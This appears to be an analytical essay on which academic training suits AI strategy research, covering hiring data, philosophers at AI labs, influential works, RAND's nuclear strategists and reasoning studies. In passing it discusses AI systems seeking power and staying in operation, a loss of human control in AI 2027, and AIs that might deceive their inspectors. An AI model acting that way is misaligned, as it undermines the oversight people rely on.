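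Employers cannot easily train beginners. MATS Research found that technical organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire those who can work alone almost immediately. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which provides AI safety courses, reports the same demand for people who can own and lead a project. 80,000 Hours is more encouraging, saying that nobody needs ten years' experience, though it was writing in a newsletter for job hunters. Its claim is compatible with the others if a person with two years in government can already run a policy project unaided.

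According to MATS Research, research taste is perhaps the most essential skill for technical posts and the hardest to develop. Governance employers mainly found that candidates lacked direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and MATS's interviewees thought that much of this knowledge cannot be learned from reading. This supports the commenter's advice to Flynn's readers to spend time inside institutions. But governance was the smaller part of the 23 interviews, and the findings are one interviewer's synthesis, without counts of how many interviewees made each point.

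The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior people who carry out technical tasks within two to five years, and to increase demand for people with research taste and strategic judgement. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. The forecast fits the experiments with AI agents, but a reader who asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up was told that nobody had formally checked.

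Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security vacancies from 80,000 Hours' job board, up to March 2026. The board's staff had tagged each posting with the most important skills for the job. Research was tagged in 43% of postings, policy in 24.4% and software engineering in 20.7%. Only 44 postings (1.2%) had a legal tag.

| Type of employer | Postings | Most common skills |
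|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |

Many jobs combine skills. Nearly half of the 890 policy postings (414) also asked for research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of evidence on hiring, found little information about governance, but some of it suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy skills. Among 349 leadership posts, Zurek found that 52.4% asked for management and only 8.6% for research, so the abilities that make someone a good strategy researcher may prepare them poorly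 for running an organisation.

The tags don't show whether employers want philosophers. The board has no tag for philosophy or conceptual analysis, and posts for a moral philosopher and a statistician could both count as research. The board listed its strategy tag under operations until mid-2024, which suggests that the tag mostly means planning for an organisation. Zurek also warns that employers fill many posts, especially senior ones, without advertising them. The board could therefore leave out a large share of the posts in this field, which has some 50 people who often hire through friends.

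### Philosophers at AI companies

AI companies have hired philosophers. *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), a list on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, named four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind in March. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic. Daily Nous says the list is incomplete. The news site Observer reports that Google DeepMind also hired Henry Shevlin of Cambridge University to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and "AGI readiness", meaning preparation for AI with human-like general abilities.

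Most of the work described concerns how a model should behave. Amanda Askell shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models and led the latest version of Claude's constitution, a 78-page document of principles for the models' behaviour that the company published in January 2026. According to *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, an Economist article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, Claude's constitutions have drawn on Immanuel Kant, Apple's terms of service and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Writing a constitution requires skills that moral philosophers practise constantly, namely choosing between strict rules, such as a ban on lying, and instructions to weigh costs against benefits, and working out what each choice would imply in awkward cases.

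Someone writing a constitution for Claude might decide whether it may mislead a user to prevent a crime. A researcher in long-run strategy might instead ask whether one company should write the rules for a system that millions of people consult, or what happens if its competitors write worse rules. Skill in describing a good character is not enough to answer these questions, which involve competition, regulation and the balance of power.

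Work on strategy and work on AI character overlap. Forethought's research interests include the character of AI models, because AI advisers could affect how well people reason about morality. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report on power-seeking AI, joined Anthropic in 2025 after seven years at Open Philanthropy and now works on Claude's character. His move shows that one person can do both jobs, but not that most philosophers hired for character work would be good at strategy. The "AGI readiness" part of Shevlin's role may turn out to be closer to strategy than the rest.

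Other philosophers listed by Daily Nous or its readers work on AI governance and cybersecurity at RAND and on AI policy at Meta. One reader, Samuel Elgin, does light consulting for AI firms. He gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its answer and reports how well it reasoned. He does none of the programming. Another reader, about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance, found that most jobs at AI firms required programming skills that the degree had not taught.

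Some coverage links these hires to good employment figures for philosophers. The article reprinted in the Hindustan Times cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York data showing that 5.1% of American philosophy graduates were unemployed in 2024, compared with 7% of computer science graduates. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, told The Economist that students receive offers before they graduate and called the departure of academics a "haemorrhaging". But Observer reports that graduates in philosophy and religion had median pay of $65,000 in 2023, below the $70,000 average for all graduates, and that their most common profession was law.

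These statistics have very little to do with AI strategy. They cover every kind of job, and the unemployment figures predate the hires of 2025 and 2026. A few dozen posts would be too few to noticeably change the rate for a whole country's philosophy graduates. The difference of 1.9 percentage points may also be a selection effect, if philosophy attracts students who would have found work whatever they studied. Robert Long, who leads the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI, told Observer that jobs at AI companies are unlikely to change the market for philosophers dramatically. He expected more from the growth of research centres on AI and ethics, but described the job market as difficult and stressful for many people.

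### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics suspect that some companies hire philosophers to look responsible. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* summarises this charge of "ethics-washing" from articles in Wired and The Atlantic. Having a philosopher on staff suggests that a company takes safety seriously and that its models are advanced enough to deserve a serious thinker's attention. Even philosophers with full research freedom ultimately answer to investors. Some academics fear that such research will become part of the companies' marketing, or that the industry's pace will encourage hasty work.

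Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, replied in Observer that the companies are choosing good people who examine the issues, not just people to handle public relations. He knows some of the hires well, including Shevlin, whom he taught as a doctoral student, so he is better informed but less independent. He answers the suggestion that the hires are merely decorative, but not the worry about incentives, because an excellent philosopher improves a company's image more than a mediocre one would, whether or not managers follow the philosopher's advice.

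A company's decisions would be better evidence. The charge would be much weaker if a company delayed a profitable product because its philosophers objected, or let them publish an argument that embarrassed it. Claude's constitution is some evidence against the charge, since philosophers led the writing of a document that Anthropic uses to shape its main product. But the constitution is also good publicity, so it cannot show what Anthropic would do if ethics and revenue conflicted.

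Strategy researchers at an AI company face a greater conflict of interest than researchers who work on a model's character. Making Claude more honest may well help Anthropic sell it, but a strategy researcher might conclude that all the leading companies should slow down or accept an outside regulator. Engineers and economists employed by a company face the same conflict, so an employer's independence may matter as much as a researcher's discipline when the question is whether the employer should exist in its present form.

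## The training of people who wrote influential strategy research

Job adverts show what employers expect of people who have not yet done the work. Another approach is to take influential research and look up what its authors studied.

### Eight works and their authors

All the works in this table had some visible effect on researchers, funders or politicians. For works by several people, the table gives the training of the lead author and some co-authors.

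| Work | Authors' training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (2014), Nick Bostrom | Philosophy (PhD), with physics, mathematical logic, AI and computational neuroscience | Became a bestseller and brought FHI far more money |
| AI Governance: A Research Agenda (2018), Allan Dafoe | Political science (PhD) | Guided the early work of the group that became GovAI |
| Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors (2020), Ajeya Cotra | Electrical engineering and computer science (bachelor's) | Informed Carlsmith's report and Holden Karnofsky's series The Most Important Century |
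| AI 2027 (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others | Kokotajlo: philosophy (unfinished PhD). Lifland: computer science. Scott Alexander: philosophy, then medicine | US Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it |
| Gradual Disempowerment (2025), Jan Kulveit and others | Kulveit: physics. David Krueger and David Duvenaud: machine learning | Researchers now try to measure disempowerment by AI, which 80,000 Hours credits partly to macrostrategy |
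| AI-Enabled Coups (2025), Tom Davidson and others | Davidson: physics and philosophy | Helped to move power concentration up 80,000 Hours' ranking of problems, according to Forethought |
| Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse | Both: philosophy | 80,000 Hours recommends it as an example of macrostrategy |
| AI as Normal Technology (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Both: computer science | The New Yorker presented it as the main alternative to AI 2027 |

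Philosophy is the most common subject. Four of the eight lead authors (Bostrom, Kokotajlo, Davidson and MacAskill) studied it for years, but only MacAskill is mainly a moral philosopher. Bostrom's curriculum vitae lists a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and AI, a master's in philosophy and physics, and a thesis in computational neuroscience. His philosophy doctorate was on a problem in probability. The table is therefore better evidence for training in analytic philosophy combined with a science than for training in ethics.

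The effects also differ greatly in size. A bestseller that multiplies an institute's budget has far more effect than a work recommended on a careers website. Vance's remark shows that AI 2027 reached the White House, but he could have read it without changing any decision.

### Philosophy and physics in Superintelligence

*Superintelligence* argues that a machine far cleverer than people could be dangerous even if nobody built it to do harm. Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, in response to the objection that such a machine would be wise enough to behave well.

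Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral truths would motivate a perfectly rational being. If they would, the thesis looks false. Bostrom avoids the dispute by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have that skill without being rational in any richer sense. Someone who had never studied philosophy could have thought of this definition, but would have been less likely to notice that the argument needed it.

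Bostrom then argues that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with almost any goal, so machines with very different goals might all seek power. Thorstad, another philosopher, objected that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it.

The book's argument about speed relies more on scientific training. Bostrom writes the growth of a system's intelligence *I* as

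d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *O* is the effort that goes into improving the system and *R* is how hard it is to improve. Suppose the system does most of the work itself, so that *O* is proportional to *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If improvement gets easier as the system gets cleverer, so that *R* is proportional to 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*² for some constant *k*. A system that starts at *I*₀ then reaches infinite intelligence at time 1/(*kI*₀). No real system could do that, so the result means that growth would speed up until something outside the equation stopped it. If *R* rises faster than *I*, on the other hand, progress slows down.

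This mathematics is elementary for a physicist. Measuring *O* or *R* is harder, and nobody knows how to do it, so the equation helps readers tell the cases apart but doesn't show which is more likely.

### Engineering in Cotra's forecast

In her report, Cotra tried to predict when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would take, then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger.

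Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra took her estimates from biology. If the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it has performed about 10<sup>24</sup> by the age of thirty, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10<sup>41</sup>. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which combined brain size with evidence on how much data artificial neural networks need. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

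The lowest and highest estimates are 17 powers of ten apart. If the computation a developer can afford grew tenfold every three years, those estimates would imply dates 51 years apart. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much weight each estimate gets, which is a matter of judgement. Companies have since trained many models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the early ones did not transform the economy, which is evidence against the lowest estimate.

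An engineer's training suits this method of dividing an unknown quantity into parts that can be estimated separately. But the figure for the brain, the most biological number in the forecast, came from a report that Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting neuroscientists. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second was probably enough to match the brain, and considered anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible. A reader who knew only the two researchers' degrees would probably have expected the engineer to supply this estimate.

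### Grading AI 2027

Most of these works make claims that nobody can check yet. AI 2027, a detailed story published in April 2025, is an exception because it gives numbers and dates for many of its predictions. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings humanity loses control.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027*, a story they had co-written, with what had happened so far. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they concluded that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the story.

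| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The test score had started at 72% and rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 also expected too much, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the best score was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, whereas AI 2027's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was close.

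The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped 15 predictions into categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. The plain average of the predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred categories because seven predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less central. That is sensible, but readers who disagree could fairly say that the story was only slightly too fast.

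One grade changed because the forecasters had drawn a path incorrectly in a graph. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that path, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in their 2025 model. Another low grade concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. In a dispute about the scoring on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who seems to be one of the forecasters attributed this grade mainly to a revised starting point. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, explained that its estimate for early 2025 predated an experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In that experiment, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

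None of these errors looks like a failure of conceptual analysis. Better data would have corrected the estimate of AI's usefulness, a second check would have caught the faulty graph, and knowledge of the industry might have helped with the gap between companies. A philosopher led the project, but his co-author Lifland was a computer scientist who, according to the scenario's author notes, had the best all-time record on RAND's forecasting platform. Because they worked as a team, this single case cannot show which member's training helped.

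Kokotajlo had also predicted, in a 2021 blog post, how AI would develop over the next five years. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he was nearly all correct, apart from errors such as placing American limits on chip exports in 2024 when they came in 2022. Alexander was promoting their joint project, so he had a reason to be generous, but anyone can check the 2021 post against what happened.

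The forecasters also graded their own predictions. Some of the qualitative predictions were easy to get right, as the forecasters admit in one case. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. AI 2027's most important claims, about a rapid takeoff and a loss of control, have the same problem or concern later years.

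It is also unclear whose forecast the story represents. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He also said a detailed story is useful even if it is unlikely to come true as written. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

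### Why the table misleads

The table lists only people who succeeded and, as with hiring, their number means little without the number who tried. Let *p* be the philosophers' share of the successful authors and *q* their share of everyone who attempted such work. Their success rate divided by everyone else's is then

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *p*)].

Since half the lead authors in the table studied philosophy, *p* is ½ and the ratio becomes (1 − *q*)/*q*. If a quarter of those who tried were philosophers, philosophers succeeded three times as often as others. If half were, the two groups succeeded equally often, and if three quarters were, philosophers succeeded a third as often. Nobody knows *q*, because many people wrote long posts on AI strategy for online forums and then gave up, and no register lists what they had studied.

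Influence is also easiest to find within one community. Bostrom and Dafoe worked at FHI, Cotra at Open Philanthropy, and Davidson and MacAskill at Forethought. Open Philanthropy funded FHI and once employed Davidson. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which shares these organisations' outlook and is the source for several of the effects in the table. Its guide to macrostrategy recommends four of the eight works but leaves out AI as Normal Technology, which argues that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did.

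The magazine Asterisk reports that 50,000 researchers, policymakers and others read Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, and that Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Someone at the center who listed influential works might include several by computer scientists and sociologists and none by anyone at Forethought. The share of philosophers in such a table therefore depends partly on whom its compiler asks.

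### A study of the AI safety community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and four colleagues (2024) studied, as anthropologists might, how people worried about catastrophe from AI build and maintain an epistemic culture. An epistemic culture is a group's shared habits for producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. The researchers examined four of this community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

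In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed explains that her team began by looking at who had received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, before his company collapsed in 2022. They also studied 80,000 Hours' advice and job board. In related research, they asked people what they do all day when they work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend.

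Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the activities reinforce one another. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who reads Superintelligence in a campus group and follows the debate in online forums. The student then takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading the forums' papers on safety. At each stage, people with the same assumptions provide the reading, give the advice and set the standard for good work. A prize competition can have the same effect if the judges are more easily convinced by arguments that start from familiar premises.

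Ahmed is concerned that people in the community think too much alike. She told Overthink that many of them had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. She found the field less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggests and thought its members picked convenient ideas from philosophy and geopolitics. She also said most of the people she interviewed were sincere, and not all of them accepted effective altruism or longtermism.

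The different degrees in the table of eight works do not guarantee different ways of thinking. A physicist, a philosopher and an engineer who have all read Bostrom and post on the same forum may share more assumptions than each does with colleagues in the field they trained in. A hiring manager who wants staff with differing views would have to look beyond degree subjects.

Other evidence for insularity comes mostly from technical research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is small enough to be compatible with a true share of up to about 28% citing such a check. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that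 97.1% had appeared at conferences and journals for machine learning or language processing, and that about 1% studied people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints that newcomers to one area of safety research keep rediscovering methods that academics already know. Transformer had some reason to soften its criticism, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds many of the groups criticised.

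*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, maps who works with whom on AI safety and finds that people with hybrid credentials connect universities with companies.

Ahmed and colleagues show how shared assumptions could spread, but they do not compare the community's conclusions with those of a more varied group. A uniform group can be right, and we cannot learn from the paper how often this one is. The critics also have their own circle. According to Princeton CITP, the team worked together at the centre that Narayanan now directs. Their paper appeared in a special issue about AI and power. In an interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes an editor saying that the issue's contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors arranged this because they thought other journals were unwelcoming to criticism of power. People in AI safety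 give a similar reason for publishing on their own forums, since most academics dismissed their topic for years.

### Nuclear strategists at RAND

Research on nuclear strategy in the 1950s offers an older comparison. The atomic bomb was new, no general had fought a war in which both sides had it, and no university taught nuclear strategy. Much of the research took place at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force.

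| Strategist | Training | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Wohlstetter | Mathematical logic and philosophy of science | Study of bomber bases |
| Thomas Schelling | Economics (PhD) | Theory of threats and bargaining |
| Herman Kahn | Physics (left before a PhD) | Scenarios of how a nuclear war might start and end |
| Bernard Brodie | International relations (PhD) | Early theory of deterrence |
| Olaf Helmer | Mathematics and philosophy (a PhD in each) | Delphi method for combining experts' judgements |

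The group's training was as mixed as that of the AI authors, and Flynn named one member, Schelling, as a model for disentanglement research. Brodie, who had the most obviously relevant degree, reached the central idea early, writing in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and would now have to be to prevent them. Schelling later showed how two countries that both want peace can still drift into war, because each fears that the other is about to attack out of fear. Making that argument required an economist's habit of working out what each side expects the other to do, and hardly any military knowledge.

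Helmer's contribution is the closest to philosophy. With Nicholas Rescher, another philosopher, he argued that subjects without exact laws can still use expert judgement in a disciplined way. He and Norman Dalkey put this into practice with the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs would cut American arms production by a given amount. Their highest estimate was at first a hundred times the lowest, but only about twice the lowest after several rounds. The method brought the experts closer to agreement, but nobody could test whether it had made their estimates more accurate.

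### Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how it should choose and build overseas bases for its bombers. Its most common bomber, the B-47, could not reach the Soviet Union from America and return without refuelling, so bases near the target looked efficient. Wohlstetter found the question dull at first, but he took it on with Fred Hoffman, Henry Rowen and Robert Lutz, who knew economics and engineering.

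The team compared four ways of basing bombers: close to the Soviet Union, at a middle distance, in the United States with refueling in the air, and in the United States with refueling at overseas airfields on the way. For each, the team calculated how the distances to targets, supplies and Soviet airfields affected cost and effectiveness. Bases close to the Soviet Union shortened the bombers' journey but were also easier for Soviet bombers to reach.

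Wohlstetter's most important step was to ask how many bombers would be left if the Soviet Union attacked first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a budget pays for 100 bombers at bases near the enemy, or for 70 in the United States because refuelling is expensive. If a surprise attack destroys 80% of the nearby bombers and 20% of the distant ones, 20 survive in the first case and 56 in the second, so the cheaper bases leave a much weaker force. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the team estimated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75% to 85% of the B-47s at overseas bases.

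The study, which RAND issued in 1954, recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas airfields mainly to refuel them. By then the team had given more than ninety briefings, and the Air Force had adopted the main idea in 1953.

Wohlstetter did not need formal logic for this work, but his training may have helped him see that the Air Force had asked how to deliver bombers cheaply when it should have asked how to ensure that enough of them survived. This conceptual analysis produced a question that economists and engineers could answer with data on range, fuel and blast damage. He had also worked in wartime production and in the housing industry, so it is hard to attribute his success to his degree.

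### Doubts about the strategists' influence

Kaplan's 1983 book The Wizards of Armageddon presents the strategists as a small group whose ideas shaped American nuclear policy. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he brought several of them or their colleagues into the Pentagon, including Rowen and the economists Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven. In 1962 McNamara announced a strategy, developed partly at RAND, of aiming first at military targets and sparing cities. Kaplan also criticizes some of their work. He describes how strategists relied on greatly exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles, and he doubts that anybody could have controlled a nuclear war in the way they imagined.

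The historian Bruce Kuklick is more sceptical about their influence, arguing in Blind Oracles (2006) that officials mostly used experts' ideas to justify decisions they had made for other reasons. If he is right, a strategist's fame shows that officials found the ideas convenient, which has little to do with whether the strategist reasoned well.

The bomber study supports Kaplan's view, because the Air Force had planned to rely on overseas bases and changed its plans. But Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, already preferred a force that could fly from the United States, so the study may have strengthened a side that would have won anyway. The strategy of sparing cities fits Kuklick's view better. McNamara soon stopped emphasising it, partly because the Air Force used it to demand more weapons, and turned to a simpler standard that helped him limit spending. RAND's clearest success therefore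 concerned a narrow question with measurable quantities and a willing client, while its influence on grand strategy is much more doubtful.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Air Force paid for RAND's research, gave its researchers secret data and could act on the results. There are far fewer researchers working on long-run AI strategy, and private companies hold most of the data they want. Those companies have commercial reasons to ignore advice to slow down. Even a researcher as able as Wohlstetter might find no one with both the authority and the willingness to act on a study.

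Nuclear weapons were also easier to study than future AI systems are. By 1951 physicists had measured what a bomb of a given size does to an aircraft on a runway, and the range of a B-47 was known. AI strategists have no such measurements. Some of the AI systems that worry them might also anticipate an inspection and try to deceive the inspector, which a bomb cannot do. Schelling's theory of how rivals read each other's intentions may apply to such systems, but he developed it for governments run by people.

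The main claims of both fields are hard to test. There has been no nuclear war, which may mean that deterrence worked or that the world was lucky. Enthoven is said to have told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. This was a fair defence of civilians without military experience, but it also meant that no nuclear war had tested the civilians' own theories.

RAND also provides almost no evidence about the value of training in moral philosophy, because its philosophers were logicians and none of the five strategists worked mainly on ethics. Kahn's On Thermonuclear War (1960) calmly compared outcomes involving tens of millions of deaths, and the mathematician James Newman attacked it in Scientific American as a tract on how to plan and justify mass murder. Kahn thought that refusing to compare terrible outcomes would make the worst of them more likely. A moral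 philosopher might have helped to separate the question of whether such comparisons are permissible from that of how many deaths a policy could justify, but RAND had not hired one to do that.

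## Studies of how academic training affects reasoning

Wohlstetter had studied logic, but he might have asked the same question about bombers if he hadn't. To find out what a subject teaches, researchers have to test people before and after they study it and compare them with people who studied something else. Some have done this with students, and others have tested professional philosophers. The problems in these tests were short and much tidier than anything in AI strategy.

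### Philosophy students' test scores

American philosophy students have done well on graduate entrance tests since at least the 1980s, but this may be because philosophy attracts strong students. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, tried to account for this using surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students answered one survey on arrival and another at the end of their final year.

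Three of the five outcomes are test scores: the verbal and quantitative parts of the GRE, a general test for graduate school, and the LSAT, the test for law school, which consists mostly of logic. The other two come from questionnaires in which students describe themselves. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* lists the questions on the Habits of Mind scale, including one about how often students support their opinions with a logical argument. The Pluralistic Orientation scale mainly measures open-mindedness. No student supplied all five results, because the surveys stopped collecting GRE and LSAT scores after 2004 and added the questionnaires in 2010.

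Philosophy attracted strong students. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57% higher odds of majoring in philosophy. The same difference in scores corresponded to 34% higher odds for Habits of Mind and 13% for Pluralistic Orientation. SAT mathematics scores made no significant difference.

Prinzing and Vazquez therefore adjusted the final scores for scores at entry. In an invented example, Anna enters college with 650 on the verbal SAT and studies philosophy, while Ben enters with 550 and studies business. Four years later, Anna gets 610 on the GRE Verbal and Ben gets 520, a gap of 90 points. If students who enter with 650 usually get 580 on the GRE, and those who enter with 550 usually get 520, then Anna has done 30 points better than expected and Ben exactly as expected. The other 60 points of the gap reflect their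 difference at entry. Prinzing and Vazquez made this comparison for all students at once and allowed for differences between colleges. For the questionnaires, they adjusted for each student's first-year answers.

| Outcome | Adjusted averages, philosophy and other majors | Difference in standard deviations | Philosophy's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 and 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 majors |
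| LSAT | 157 and 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | No significant difference | – | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | – | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | – | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

Philosophy majors' lead in these rankings is small. If scores are normally distributed, a philosophy major would beat another student with the same SAT score about 63% of the time on the GRE Verbal and 60% of the time on the LSAT. An employer who relied on the degree alone would often choose the weaker candidate. The ranks are also imprecise for subjects with few students. Some readers of Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers* were surprised that music and art education majors did well on the adjusted LSAT list, and others pointed to the wide margins of error.

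Philosophy majors had no advantage on the GRE Quantitative, which suggests that a philosophy degree improves quantitative reasoning no more than the average degree does. This matters for strategy research because Forethought asks for quantitative as well as conceptual reasoning.

### Doubts about the adjustment

Philosophy's average GRE and LSAT scores would look too high if only its best students took the tests. Prinzing and Vazquez found that high SAT scores predicted taking the tests no more strongly among philosophy majors than among other majors. When they repeated the analysis, giving more weight to students whose backgrounds make the groups comparable, the estimated gains were similar, at about 30 points on the GRE Verbal and 2 on the LSAT.

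However, the SAT has no logic section, so philosophy students may have been better at logic before college without this showing in their SAT scores. The LSAT result could partly reflect that. The GRE Verbal result is more reliable because the SAT also tests verbal ability, but it does so imperfectly, so adjusting for SAT scores removes only part of the difference at entry. If philosophy students' higher ability raised their GRE scores by 40 points and the SAT captured 90% of it, selection would still account for 4 of the 33 points, which is too few to explain the whole result.

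People who choose philosophy might have improved faster in any subject, perhaps because they enjoy difficult books. This possibility is harder to rule out, because adjusting for scores at entry does not address it. A commenter on Daily Nous claimed that economists no longer take such adjustments seriously for this kind of reason. That seems too dismissive of a study that followed the same students for four years, but only a randomised experiment could settle the matter, and few students would agree to have their degree assigned at random.

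The questionnaires are weaker evidence than the tests. Philosophy students learn they are supposed to give logical arguments and welcome criticism, so after four years they may be more willing to say they do. Students also reported their own test scores, though it is less obvious why philosophy students would exaggerate these more than other students.

A year earlier, the same researchers had found no strong evidence either way in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2024), which reviewed research on schoolchildren, college students and adults and added some new data. They tested students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course with questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. One question was what place you are in if you pass the person in second place in a race. The answer is second. The new students gave more correct answers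 than American adults in general, including those with graduate degrees, although hardly any of the students could have studied philosophy before.

The review also cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which did not find that philosophy courses improved critical thinking more than other courses did. This does not directly contradict the 2025 result, because a full degree in philosophy may have an effect that a single course does not. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest that future work compare philosophy majors with students who took only a few courses, which would test this. Their study also cannot show whether students who concentrate on ethics gain as much as those who concentrate on metaphysics.

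Strategy organisations often hire people with education beyond a first degree, and at that level the advantage is harder to find. The 2024 review reanalysed a survey in which people with doctorates in philosophy did no better on logic, reflectiveness or open-mindedness than people with other doctorates or professional degrees, such as physicians and lawyers. Both groups scored close to the maximum, so the questions may have been too easy to show a difference.

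### What graduate students learn in different fields

*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) examined whether different subjects improve different kinds of reasoning. The researchers tested 396 first-year graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan and compared them with third-year students. They also retested 206 of the first-years two years later, which is better evidence because it follows the same people.

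Some questions concerned statistics and research methods. In one, a baseball player leads the league after two weeks with a batting average of .450, yet nobody has ever finished a season with an average that high. The best explanation is that such a player has probably been lucky so far. In another, a mayor defends his police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12%. The strongest rebuttal is that crime fell by 18% in the two nearest similar cities. An AI strategist would need the same reasoning to judge whether a safety law reduced accidents if they also became rarer in places without the law.

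Other questions tested conditional logic. In one, an airport official must check that every passenger entering the country has been vaccinated against cholera. Each passenger's form gives their travel status on one side and their vaccinations on the other, and the official can see only one side. The official should turn over the forms marked "entering" and the forms that list no cholera vaccination. Many people also want to turn over the forms that do list it, but those passengers cannot be breaking the rule.

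Over two years, the psychology students improved greatly on statistics and methods, and the medical students improved substantially. The law and chemistry students made no significant progress. The psychology, medical and law students improved on conditional logic, but the chemistry students did not. Practice on the test does not explain the gains, because medical and law students who took it twice in about six weeks did no better the second time.

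Lehman and colleagues then gave a shorter version to psychology and chemistry students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first and third years, adjusted for GRE scores. The first-year and third-year groups were made up of different students.

| Field | Statistics and methods | Conditional logic |
|---|---|---|
| Social science branches of psychology | 40.5 to 64.2 | 32.7 to 51.6 |
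| Natural science branches of psychology | 47.4 to 36.1 | 53.3 to 36.1 |
| Chemistry | 29.0 to 33.8 | 39.3 to 31.3 |

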